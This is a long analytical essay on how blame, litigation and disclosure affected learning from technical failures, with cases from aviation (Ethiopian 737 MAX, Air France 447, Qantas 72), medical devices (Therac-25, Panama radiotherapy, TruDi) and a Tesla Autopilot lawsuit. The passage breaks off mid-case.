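The countries investigating the Ethiopian crash never fully agreed on its causes. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 blamed MCAS and traced the sensor's failure to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft was built. The NTSB agreed about MCAS, but thought something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and torn off its vane. It also thought the report should have covered the pilots' actions, especially their failure to reduce the engines' thrust. The BEA, which had helped Ethiopia read the flight recorders, made a similar criticism of the report's coverage of the crew.

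Under Annex 13, Ethiopia should have appended these comments. The NTSB said Ethiopia instead linked to an outdated version and added findings that were not in the draft. The NTSB and the BEA published their comments on their own websites.

Each agency had a national interest in its explanation, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the NTSB represented the country that designed the aircraft. The physical evidence of an impact seems to support the NTSB's explanation of the sensor failure, but the main fix was the same either way, because an airliner should survive the loss of one sensor whether a bird or an electrical fault destroys it. The disagreement about the crew mattered more for other airlines, which would have benefited from a careful account of why trained pilots struggled with the recommended procedure.

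### The warnings before Air France 447

The makers and operators of the Airbus A330 exchanged a lot of information about its Pitot tubes before Flight 447 crashed in June 2009. The French company Thales made the tubes, Airbus chose and approved them, and Air France flew with them. The BEA traced what the three companies told one another.

The Thales tube on the aircraft was a model meant to fix an earlier problem. In 2001 French regulators ordered airlines to replace the A330's original Goodrich tubes, which had given false speeds, probably because of ice crystals or water. Airlines could choose a newer Goodrich tube or the Thales one. Both passed tests stricter than the regulations required, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions at high altitude, and scientists did not fully understand the ice crystals there.

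In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales tube, which it said performed better in heavy rain and severe icing. Air France had not had such problems on its long-haul aircraft, so it decided to replace the old tubes only as they failed. Between May 2008 and March 2009, its pilots reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude, seven of them with a stall warning. After the accident, Air France searched its flight data and found six more cases that no pilot had reported as a safety event.

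In September and October 2008, Air France asked Airbus what was causing the failures and whether the newer Thales tube would help. Airbus blamed ice crystals and said the newer tube was unlikely to make much difference. In November, Airbus removed the claim about icing from its recommendation. Air France asked for a root cause analysis and suggested Goodrich tubes instead.

Thales then ran new tests, and in April 2009 Airbus told Air France that the newer tube did seem to perform much better in ice crystals. Air France decided to replace the tubes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off with the old tubes.

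The airline reported its incidents and Airbus answered its questions, so nobody in this exchange seems to have hidden the failures in order to avoid blame. But Airbus's first answer was wrong, and finding a better one took about six months.

Airbus knew of more cases than any single airline. By March 2009, ten operators had told it about 16 such incidents on A330s and A340s, nine of them in 2008. Each time, it concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it kept classifying the failure as "major", a category that did not require a report to the regulator. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) learned of the recent cases in September 2008 only because the head of a smaller airline, Air Caraïbes, had written to the French authorities about two of them. Air Caraïbes had already decided to replace its tubes. EASA reviewed the cases with Airbus, agreed in March 2009 with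 the "major" classification, and did not require airlines to replace the tubes.

Classifying a loss of airspeed as only "major" depended on the assumption that airlines had trained their crews for it. Air France trained its pilots in an exercise that simulated the failure at take-off, and the pilots said it involved little or no surprise. They did not practise a sudden failure at high altitude, or repeat their stall training after qualifying on their first Airbus type. Airbus could regard the failure as manageable because airlines trained for it, and Air France could regard its training as adequate because it covered Airbus's procedure. Better tubes alone would not have corrected this interaction failure between the two organisations.

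The BEA addressed 41 recommendations to regulators and other authorities, covering training, cockpit design, simulators and the way companies learn from incidents. EASA had already ordered airlines in August 2009, long before anyone found the flight recorders, to fit Goodrich pitot tubes in at least two of the three positions on the affected aircraft.

### What did the criminal trial add?

When the BEA published its final report in July 2012, a Reuters story in Dawn described a "bitter row" between Airbus and Air France over responsibility. Airbus emphasised the pilots' mistakes, while Air France pointed to the aircraft's confusing warnings. French magistrates had put both companies under formal investigation the year before, but Thales was never on trial.

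The magistrates dropped the case in August 2019, but an appeal by families and pilots' unions revived it in 2021. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. The judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but no certain link between them and the deaths, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). The prosecution service appealed, although the trial prosecutors had concluded that they could not establish guilt.

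On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (France 24, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). Both companies said they would take the case to France's highest court. Airbus noted that the verdict contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal (Airbus, *AF447 Flight*, 2026).

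The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's own list of the faults, sets out four by Airbus:

- It did not add a cockpit message that would have explained the failure within seconds.
- It did not introduce a procedure for recovering from a full stall before the accident, although experts said the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
- It underestimated the danger of the failure by keeping it in the "major" category.
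- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew.

The court found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made poor use of their incident reports. It considered the companies' faults an indirect but certain cause of the deaths, and rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

The trial added very little engineering knowledge. The BEA had covered the incident reports, the "major" category and the gaps in training in what it published 14 years earlier. The two courts disagreed mainly about how certain a causal link must be under the law. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views.

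The appeal court judged the companies' decisions, which the BEA could not do. Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the accident concern the crew. The decisions by Airbus and Air France appear in the body of a long report, where few people outside aviation will have read them. The court said plainly that the companies should have acted differently. The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed this in its *Crash du vol AF447*, and the head of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". The verdict moved blame away from the pilots, who in Elish's terms had been the "moral crumple zone".

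EASA shared the mistake of accepting the "major" category, even if it relied heavily on Airbus's analysis. It knew of the incidents by December 2008 and agreed with the category three months later. This casts doubt on one of the court's findings, that the category had kept EASA from ordering changes to the procedure and to pilots' training and had prevented the grounding of the aircraft.

The prosecution doesn't seem to have prevented the BEA from learning what it needed. Its report describes internal meetings at Air France and the airline's private exchanges with Airbus, although both companies were already under criminal investigation. The companies may still have withheld information that nobody has discovered.

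### Qantas 72 and a repair without a cause

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Learmonth in Western Australia.

Australian investigators found that two faults had combined. One was in an air data inertial reference unit made by Northrop Grumman, one of three on the aircraft that supply the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack. The unit had begun to send false readings in short spikes. It was apparently labelling some altitude data as angle-of-attack data, so the computers received an impossibly steep angle.

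Airbus had designed the flight computers to tolerate this kind of error. When an angle-of-attack reading differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they could use the false reading. This happened on Flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to avoid a stall that wasn't happening.

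Investigators never found out what triggered the spikes. Northrop Grumman and others tested the unit for software bugs, damaged hardware and electromagnetic interference, but could not reproduce the failure. A cosmic ray might have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to confirm it. The spikes were known to have occurred on only three flights in more than 128 million hours of operation. One of those flights, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. Mechanics had tested the unit afterwards, found nothing wrong and left it in service.

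Within about a week, before the cause was known, Airbus gave airlines a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved in this way. On 27 December 2008 a similar unit failed on another Qantas A330. The crew followed the procedure, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then rewrote the part of the flight computers' software that handled angle of attack, so that spikes from one unit could no longer cause a dive, whatever produced them. Regulators made the change mandatory.

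Passengers sued both Airbus and Northrop Grumman in the United States. Airbus could have argued that Northrop Grumman's unit had sent false data, and Northrop Grumman could have argued that a well-designed aircraft should have rejected it. Airbus controlled the software that turned the bad data into a dive, so it could make the repair without Northrop Grumman admitting a fault or even finding one. The rewritten software protects against only this effect of the data spikes, and the unknown fault may still exist in other units.

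## Why were known faults in medical software slow to reach other hospitals?

Airbus gave airlines a procedure within about a week of the Qantas dive, before anyone knew the cause. Hospitals that used the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine that Elish discusses, waited far longer for a useful warning. The machine gave six known overdoses at four hospitals between June 1985 and January 1987, and the manufacturer told three of those hospitals that its machine could not have been responsible.

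*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. Leveson and Turner could find out little about how the manufacturer developed its software, so their account is better evidence of what the manufacturer told customers than of what it knew.

### What the manufacturer told each hospital

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25, which treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in front of the beam for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the strong beam almost directly. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks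 to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software in the Therac-25.

The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A 61-year-old woman felt a "red-hot sensation" and later lost a breast and the use of one arm. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, estimated she had received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that the machine could not. AECL did not investigate, and no one told the other hospitals.

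On 26 July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept pressing it after each pause until the fifth, when the machine shut down. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position. AECL wrote to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt. In September it modified the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. It later admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

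That December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a burn in parallel stripes. Staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the pattern. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later said that staff believed this because the machine had supposedly been improved after the accident in Hamilton. AECL's diagnosis of that accident was unproven, but it made the Yakima injury harder to recognise as another accident, and staff recorded the cause as unknown.

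The fourth overdose was in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, and she pressed the key to proceed. The treatment room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already getting up to find help. He died five months later.

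AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff said they knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25. They suggested the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent engineering firm ruled that out, and the hospital went back to treating patients on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another man and saw the same message. The patient died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the keystrokes with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only if somebody corrected the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough. AECL's engineer tried to reproduce the fault the next day but couldn't until Hager explained that the correction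 had to be fast. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

It is hard to tell how far fear of blame explains AECL's assurances. The Marietta patient sued in November 1985, so somebody at AECL knew of the lawsuit months before the Tyler accidents. But FDA investigators found that the company had no system for following up suspected accidents, and the people who answered hospitals' questions may not have heard about it. Disorganisation is a weaker excuse for not mentioning the Hamilton accident, which had led to a recall.

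### Why the first repairs were not enough

The Tyler fault depended on timing. After the operator entered the type of treatment, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming mistake made it check only at the start. If the operator made a correction later in those eight seconds, the screen changed and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

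As its first remedy, AECL wrote to every user on 15 April 1986, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath, but not why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL write to them again and propose a permanent repair. The company's first plan, in June, dealt mainly with the Tyler fault. The FDA then spent months asking for test plans and documents, some of which did not exist, while hospitals continued to use the machine.

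On 17 January 1987 the Therac-25 in Yakima gave another patient perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and the patient died in April. The cause was a second programming mistake. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter returned to zero after 255, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. An FDA official thought that the same mistake had probably caused the Hamilton accident, which AECL had blamed on a switch.

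Fixing only the Tyler mistake was therefore a narrow repair, and delay also mattered. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but nine months after Tyler no hospital had received them.

American and Canadian regulators did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use until after this accident. The final plan, in July 1987, added a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a sensor of this kind in September 1985.

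Physicists at different hospitals did much to spread the lesson. Frank Borger, at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler fault and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. Fuses on his machine blew whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual editing triggered the same software error, but the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam. The error was only a nuisance in the Therac-20, but AECL had reused the code in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. The result was an interaction failure. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently had not known that the two machines shared any of that code.

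Therac-25 users formed a group in the summer of 1986 and complained that AECL gave them incomplete information. The company's representative replied that it did not want to spread rumours. The users also compared safety devices they had built themselves, including one in Vancouver that AECL considered redundant. In March 1987 they met with AECL and the regulators, and according to a Canadian official, everyone agreed on the necessary changes in a day. AECL still refused to let users see the source code. Lawyers also tried to question the programmer who wrote the software, but the case was settled before they could.

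### Five shielding blocks in Panama

In 2000 the National Oncology Institute, a hospital in Panama City, worked around a limit in its software, with disastrous results. The hospital used a program from Multidata, a small company in St Louis, to calculate how long to treat each patient with its cobalt radiotherapy machine. Doctors place blocks in the machine's beam to shield healthy tissue. The program accepted up to four blocks, but one doctor wanted to use five.

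In August 2000 the hospital's physicists began entering several blocks as if they were one, by tracing a continuous line around the blocks' inner edges and then around their outer edges. *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes tests of this method. If the two loops ran in opposite directions, the program gave the right treatment time. If both ran the same way, it greatly overestimated how steeply the dose fell off inside the body and roughly doubled the treatment time to compensate. The diagram on the screen looked correct in both cases.

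*Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that the hospital treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers between August 2000 and March 2001, and that 28 of them received overdoses. By the time the IAEA's team arrived in May, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation.

Doctors had noticed unusually long-lasting diarrhoea in November and asked the physicists to review the treatments. The physicists checked the patients' charts but assumed the computer's treatment times were right, and did not find the mistake until March. The IAEA's experts pointed out that a hand calculation or a test measurement in a water tank would have caught it. They also reported that the hospital had no written procedure for changing its methods and treated 70 to 80 patients a day on one machine.

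Multidata put the responsibility on its customer. In a June press release, the company said its manual clearly stated the limit on blocks and told users to verify the results by measurement (Multidata, 2001). It warned against trying to "fool" the system.

The physicists could reasonably answer that the program accepted their shapes, drew them correctly and gave no warning. The manual did not explain how to trace a block, and said that tracing clockwise or anticlockwise made no difference. The IAEA also found that tracing a single small block with a double loop produced the same kind of error, so exceeding the limit of four blocks was not the cause.

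Multidata conceded this point two months later. In a notice dated 10 August, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2001) reprinted for American hospitals, the company said that using too many blocks had no unexpected effect, but that an outline that crossed itself could increase the treatment time by 50% to 500%. This agrees with the IAEA's tests, because a line that goes around twice in the same direction has to cross itself. Multidata was testing an addition to the program that would reject outlines that cross themselves.

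The FDA listed three contributing factors: the hospital did not verify its treatment plans, its staff entered the blocks in an unusual way, and the software misinterpreted them. The physicists' missing check and the software's fault do not excuse each other. But other hospitals with the same program most urgently needed to know which shapes it got wrong.

Users did not get a notice showing them what to avoid until August 2001, about five months after the hospital in Panama found the error. The hospital's director learned of the overdoses in mid-March, but the hospital did not tell Panama's radiation regulator until 14 May. Consultants from the MD Anderson cancer hospital in Houston came in April, reproduced the error and, according to the IAEA, reported it to Multidata. The NRC warned American hospitals on 1 June in its *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001). Multidata wrote to its customers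 three weeks later. It said it had learned of the emergency from the IAEA's and the NRC's reports and could not yet duplicate the problem, so it could only urge them to follow the manual and check their results.

The IAEA does not say exactly when the consultants contacted Multidata, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to the company. The hospital could have shortened the delay considerably by alerting Multidata and other users in March.

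Both sides were penalized later. In May 2003 Multidata agreed to a court order barring it from making and distributing medical devices. The trade magazine MD+DI reported that the FDA cited the overdoses and long-standing manufacturing problems. In 2016 the FDA found that the company had broken the order by making, repairing and exchanging equipment. The agency told hospitals to stop using all of the company's devices, according to *Radiation Therapy Devices by Multidata Systems International*, a copy of its notice.

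In Panama, prosecutors charged three physicists with second-degree murder for "introducing changes into the software", according to Channel Insider's *'We Did Nothing Wrong'*. The physicists had changed how they entered the data, but the software was as Multidata had supplied it. A court acquitted one of them and convicted the other two of involuntary manslaughter, sentencing them to four years in prison and barring them from their profession for at least as long. Baseline, citing the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa, said that the three were among only four people in the country qualified for the work. The convictions did not correct the software, and they left Panama with fewer people who could check its results.

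### Contracts that kept faults private

Some American hospitals were less free to warn each other about faults because of their contracts for electronic health record systems, which store patients' notes, test results and prescriptions.

Ross Koppel and David Kreda drew attention to these contracts in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA. The clause protected a vendor from liability even if its software contributed to a patient's injury and the vendor knew of the fault. Vendors justified this by calling doctors and nurses "learned intermediaries", experts who should notice when the software is wrong. This is fair when a mistake is obvious on the screen, but a nurse can't see that a program has dropped an old allergy from a record or applied the wrong formula.

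Koppel and Kreda found that contracts could stop hospitals from discussing software faults with others. A clause that removes a vendor's liability should, like an indemnity, make it cheaper for the vendor to admit a fault. But removing liability is not enough to make a company open, because it can still lose sales when customers hear about its mistakes.

The commentary gave no count of how common such terms were. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reported in *Health IT and Patient Safety* that these terms discouraged users from sharing what they knew about risks. It recommended that vendors let customers share details, including screenshots. Screenshots help because many faults are confusing displays that are hard to describe in words, and Multidata's own August notice relied on drawings.

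In 2015, Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts between hospitals and large vendors. Ten contained a clause that could keep a wide range of information from the public. Vendors said they needed to protect their intellectual property. The sample is small, and a clause may go unenforced for years, but a doctor who is unsure whether sharing a screenshot would breach the hospital's contract has a good reason not to share it.

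### The ban on gag clauses

Congress acted on this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the rule implementing it, 45 CFR 170.403, a developer of certified health record software may not restrict what people say about the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, or the developer's business practices in exchanging data. Most American hospitals use certified systems, partly because federal payment programmes require them.

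The strongest protection is for reports of hazards and injuries to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports from hospitals. A developer can't restrict these at all. For other communications, it may still:

- restrict its own employees and contractors;
- keep private the parts of the software that users don't see, such as source code;
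- protect its intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary;
- stop people from altering screenshots, except to annotate or resize them, and limit the number to what the point requires;
- restrict discussion of products that are still in development.

A developer may not enforce an old contract that breaks the ban on gag clauses, and it risks losing its certification if it tries. The ban remains in force in 2026. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing more than half of the technical criteria for certification, but it can't abolish the ban by rewriting its regulations, because Congress wrote the ban into the Act.

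The rule makes it legal for a hospital to warn others but doesn't require it to. It still allows hold-harmless clauses. The exception for source code would have allowed AECL to refuse its users' request, although the users could have exchanged pictures of "Malfunction 54" freely.

### Who must report a faulty device

The duty to report comes from a separate set of FDA rules, 21 CFR Part 803. When the Therac-25 accidents began, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries. According to Leveson and Turner, the US government's audit office told Congress in 1989 that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals the next year.

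| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated | Manufacturer | 30 days |
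| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A company can file a report with the FDA without admitting fault, as carmakers can with their early-warning reports. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so they can choose whether to report many near misses. None of the parties in the table has to tell other hospitals about a fault, so those hospitals have to find the reports in MAUDE, the database where the FDA publishes them.

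These rules don't suit software well. A company that supplies code only as a component of another company's device usually has no duty to report, so the device's manufacturer has to recognise that the code is at fault. The Cures Act also removed most electronic health record functions from the legal definition of a device. Tools that only write up doctors' conversations with patients, including those built on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, generally fall outside that definition too.

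Manufacturers often report adverse events late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (BMJ, 2025). Manufacturers had sent 71% of them within 30 days of learning about the event. Another 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining reports, about 15%, had missing or invalid dates. More than half of the late reports came from just three manufacturers, so the delays may reflect those companies' practices more than the industry's. The study also measured delays from when the manufacturer learned of the event, so it excluded any time the hospital took to report it.

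### Can a report identify a fault in an AI device?

Even a prompt report may not explain much. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

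Two patients who had strokes after their operations sued in Texas, alleging that the AI had contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any injury. It argued that the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong.

The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The FDA's database doesn't record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, so reports could have risen because more hospitals were using it. Surgeons can also injure an artery while the navigation is working perfectly. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which software version was running, what it displayed and where the instrument really was. In Tyler, the operator remembered every keystroke, and Hager could repeat them on a machine.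 Another hospital that reads a short report of a wrong position on a TruDi screen has no comparable sequence of steps to test.

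## Can blame and litigation also improve safety?

The simplest argument that blame helps safety is that an injured person has a reason to look for the fault, and a court can make a company disclose its records. Settling the TruDi dispute, for example, would require records of what the software displayed during the operations, and the two Texas lawsuits could force the company to hand over any it has. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, and people who accept a failure as their own may learn more from it.

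### Accepting a failure as one's own

Psychologists call a person's explanation of an outcome an attribution. An internal attribution is based on the person's own effort or ability, and an external one is based on luck, circumstances or somebody else. People tend to make internal attributions for their successes and external ones for their failures, which protects their self-image but gives them less reason to change.

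Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, predicted that people would attribute a failure to themselves more often when it was obvious who was responsible, and would then put more effort into learning from it. Field and laboratory data supported both predictions. The study is a working paper, and it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

If companies behave similarly, two firms that can blame each other will both learn less, even when neither has anything to hide. In the scooter case, the battery engineers can truthfully say that they met the specification and announced the new chemistry, and the scooter engineers that the old cells never caught fire. Neither team has much reason to re-examine its own procedures. The component maker that kept an old test result private at least had a finding to disclose, but in the scooter case nobody makes the finding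 at all.

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, whose review *You Think Failure is Hard?* covers the barriers to learning from failure, gave people questions with only two possible answers. Either "right" or "wrong" was enough to reveal the correct answer, but people learned less from "wrong". Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* and found that it shrank when people received corrective feedback. Companies may therefore learn more from an accident report that states what they should have done differently than from one that only records a failure, although findings from a quiz may not apply to product recalls.

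### Surgeons who lost patients

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009 as they learned a new way of bypassing blocked arteries without stopping the heart. It analysed 6,516 operations and counted as failures the 3% in which the patient died in hospital.

They estimated how the risk of death in each operation varied with the surgeon's own earlier successes and failures, and with those of colleagues at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

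Surgeons did worse after their own failures. Each earlier death among a surgeon's patients was associated with about 19% higher odds of death for the next patient, and each earlier success with about 0.7% lower odds. Successes were far more common, so their combined effect was large, and surgeons improved with experience overall. A colleague's failure was associated with about 3.5% lower odds of death, although this result was statistically weak.

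KC and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that surgeons blame their own failures on circumstances but their colleagues' failures on the colleagues. They had no data on whom the surgeons blamed. Another possibility is that some surgeons began taking sicker patients, which would raise both their past and future patient deaths. The researchers found no link between a patient's recorded risk and the surgeon's earlier failures, but could not rule out unrecorded risks.

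Surgeons learned more from their own failures if they had many past successes or if their colleagues had also failed. KC and colleagues suggest that past successes make a failure less threatening, so the surgeon is more willing to admit a part in it. Colleagues' failures may instead make surgeons worry about their own competence and try harder to improve. Failures at other hospitals made no significant difference. The researchers used this result to check that a profession-wide change did not explain their findings, but it also suggests that lessons from a death rarely spread to other hospitals.

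Francesca Gino worked on both the surgeon study and *'My Bad!'*. Journals retracted four of her other papers, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The replication by Keith and colleagues makes it more believable that people learn poorly from their own failures, but it did not test whether unclear responsibility makes this worse. That claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it heavily.

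### Do companies learn as people do?

KC and colleagues warn against treating an organisation as if it were a person. In their study, surgeons did worse after a patient died, while colleagues in the same hospital apparently did better. They speculate that an organisation may learn more if it replaces the manager responsible for a failure, because the people who remain find it easier to learn from somebody else's mistake. A company can also do things that a surgeon can't, such as asking a different department to investigate.

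Placing responsibility on one person has a drawback, though. Vinit Desai's study of heart bypass surgery, which Zillman (2015) reported in Fortune, found that failures concentrated in one part of an organisation led to narrower views of who was responsible, less thorough investigations and fewer changes to the whole system than failures spread across the organisation. This held whether or not the narrow view was accurate.

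These findings are compatible. A company probably learns most when it accepts that a failure was its own but doesn't blame a single employee for it. After the Tempe crash, Uber could have blamed only its safety driver, but it made wider changes that would also have protected people from the next distracted driver.

The closest evidence about companies comes from cars. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee examined all recalls from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers selling passenger cars in the United States. They asked whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or from those the government orders. A government order might push a complacent company to investigate seriously, or it might make managers defensive, so that they do only the minimum.

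Later forced recalls fell more after voluntary recalls than after forced ones. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply when they feel that outsiders threaten their autonomy. This fits the psychological studies, since a company that starts its own recall has in some sense accepted the problem.

Well-run carmakers may both recall cars voluntarily and make fewer serious mistakes, without the first causing the second. A company that has learned to recall cars before the regulator insists will also have fewer forced recalls, even if its cars are no safer. The distinction between voluntary and forced recalls is not always clear. Firestone's recall of August 2000 was formally voluntary, but it followed months of press coverage and a federal investigation. A forced recall still removes the dangerous parts, however little the company learns from it.

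### What organisations learn from being sued

For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people working on risk and patient safety in American hospitals and interviewed 35 in depth. She found that many hospitals used information from lawsuits to improve safety, although critics of malpractice law had long argued that fear of lawsuits leads people to hide errors. Some claims revealed incidents that no staff member had reported, and the evidence gathered for a case often contained details missing from the hospital's own review.

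*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) found a similar result in police departments. Officials at five departments that reviewed the suits against them found allegations that had not come through citizens' complaints or officers' own reports. Most departments, however, made little effort to learn from lawsuits, often because the city's lawyers handled the cases and settlements came out of the city's budget, so the people who supervised officers neither learned the facts nor bore the cost.

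A lawsuit can reveal why an accident happened without anyone telling the engineers who could act on the information. Firestone also had this problem. By its own account, its tyre engineers did not use evidence that its claims department held.

Schwartz's findings about hospitals seem to contradict *Lessons Lost*, which found that lawyers discouraged written reports about computer break-ins. Timing may partly explain the difference. A hospital already facing a claim must reconstruct what happened to defend itself, while a company that only fears a claim can still avoid creating the evidence. Both studies also rely on professionals' accounts of their own work, and people who run safety programmes have some incentive to think the programmes do good.

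Lawsuits can also improve safety by making accidents expensive, even when they reveal nothing. Changes in American malpractice law offer a way to test this. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that after five states capped some kinds of damages between 2003 and 2005, preventable injuries in their hospitals rose compared with states that did not adopt caps. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no such decline in care after caps, but they did find signs that care improved where the law began to hold doctors to a higher standard. Telling doctors clearly what they are responsible for may matter more than the size of the award.

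### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A recent case shows what a lawsuit can uncover and how easily it can fail to uncover it. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

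Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Their lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023. They wanted the car's "snapshot", a package of data that would show what its cameras and software had detected before the crash. Tesla searched its servers, concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and told the court that it had handed over everything it had.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers in August 2024 from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them in storage. Both sides inspected the computers that October, and the victims' experts recovered the entire snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had the data all along.

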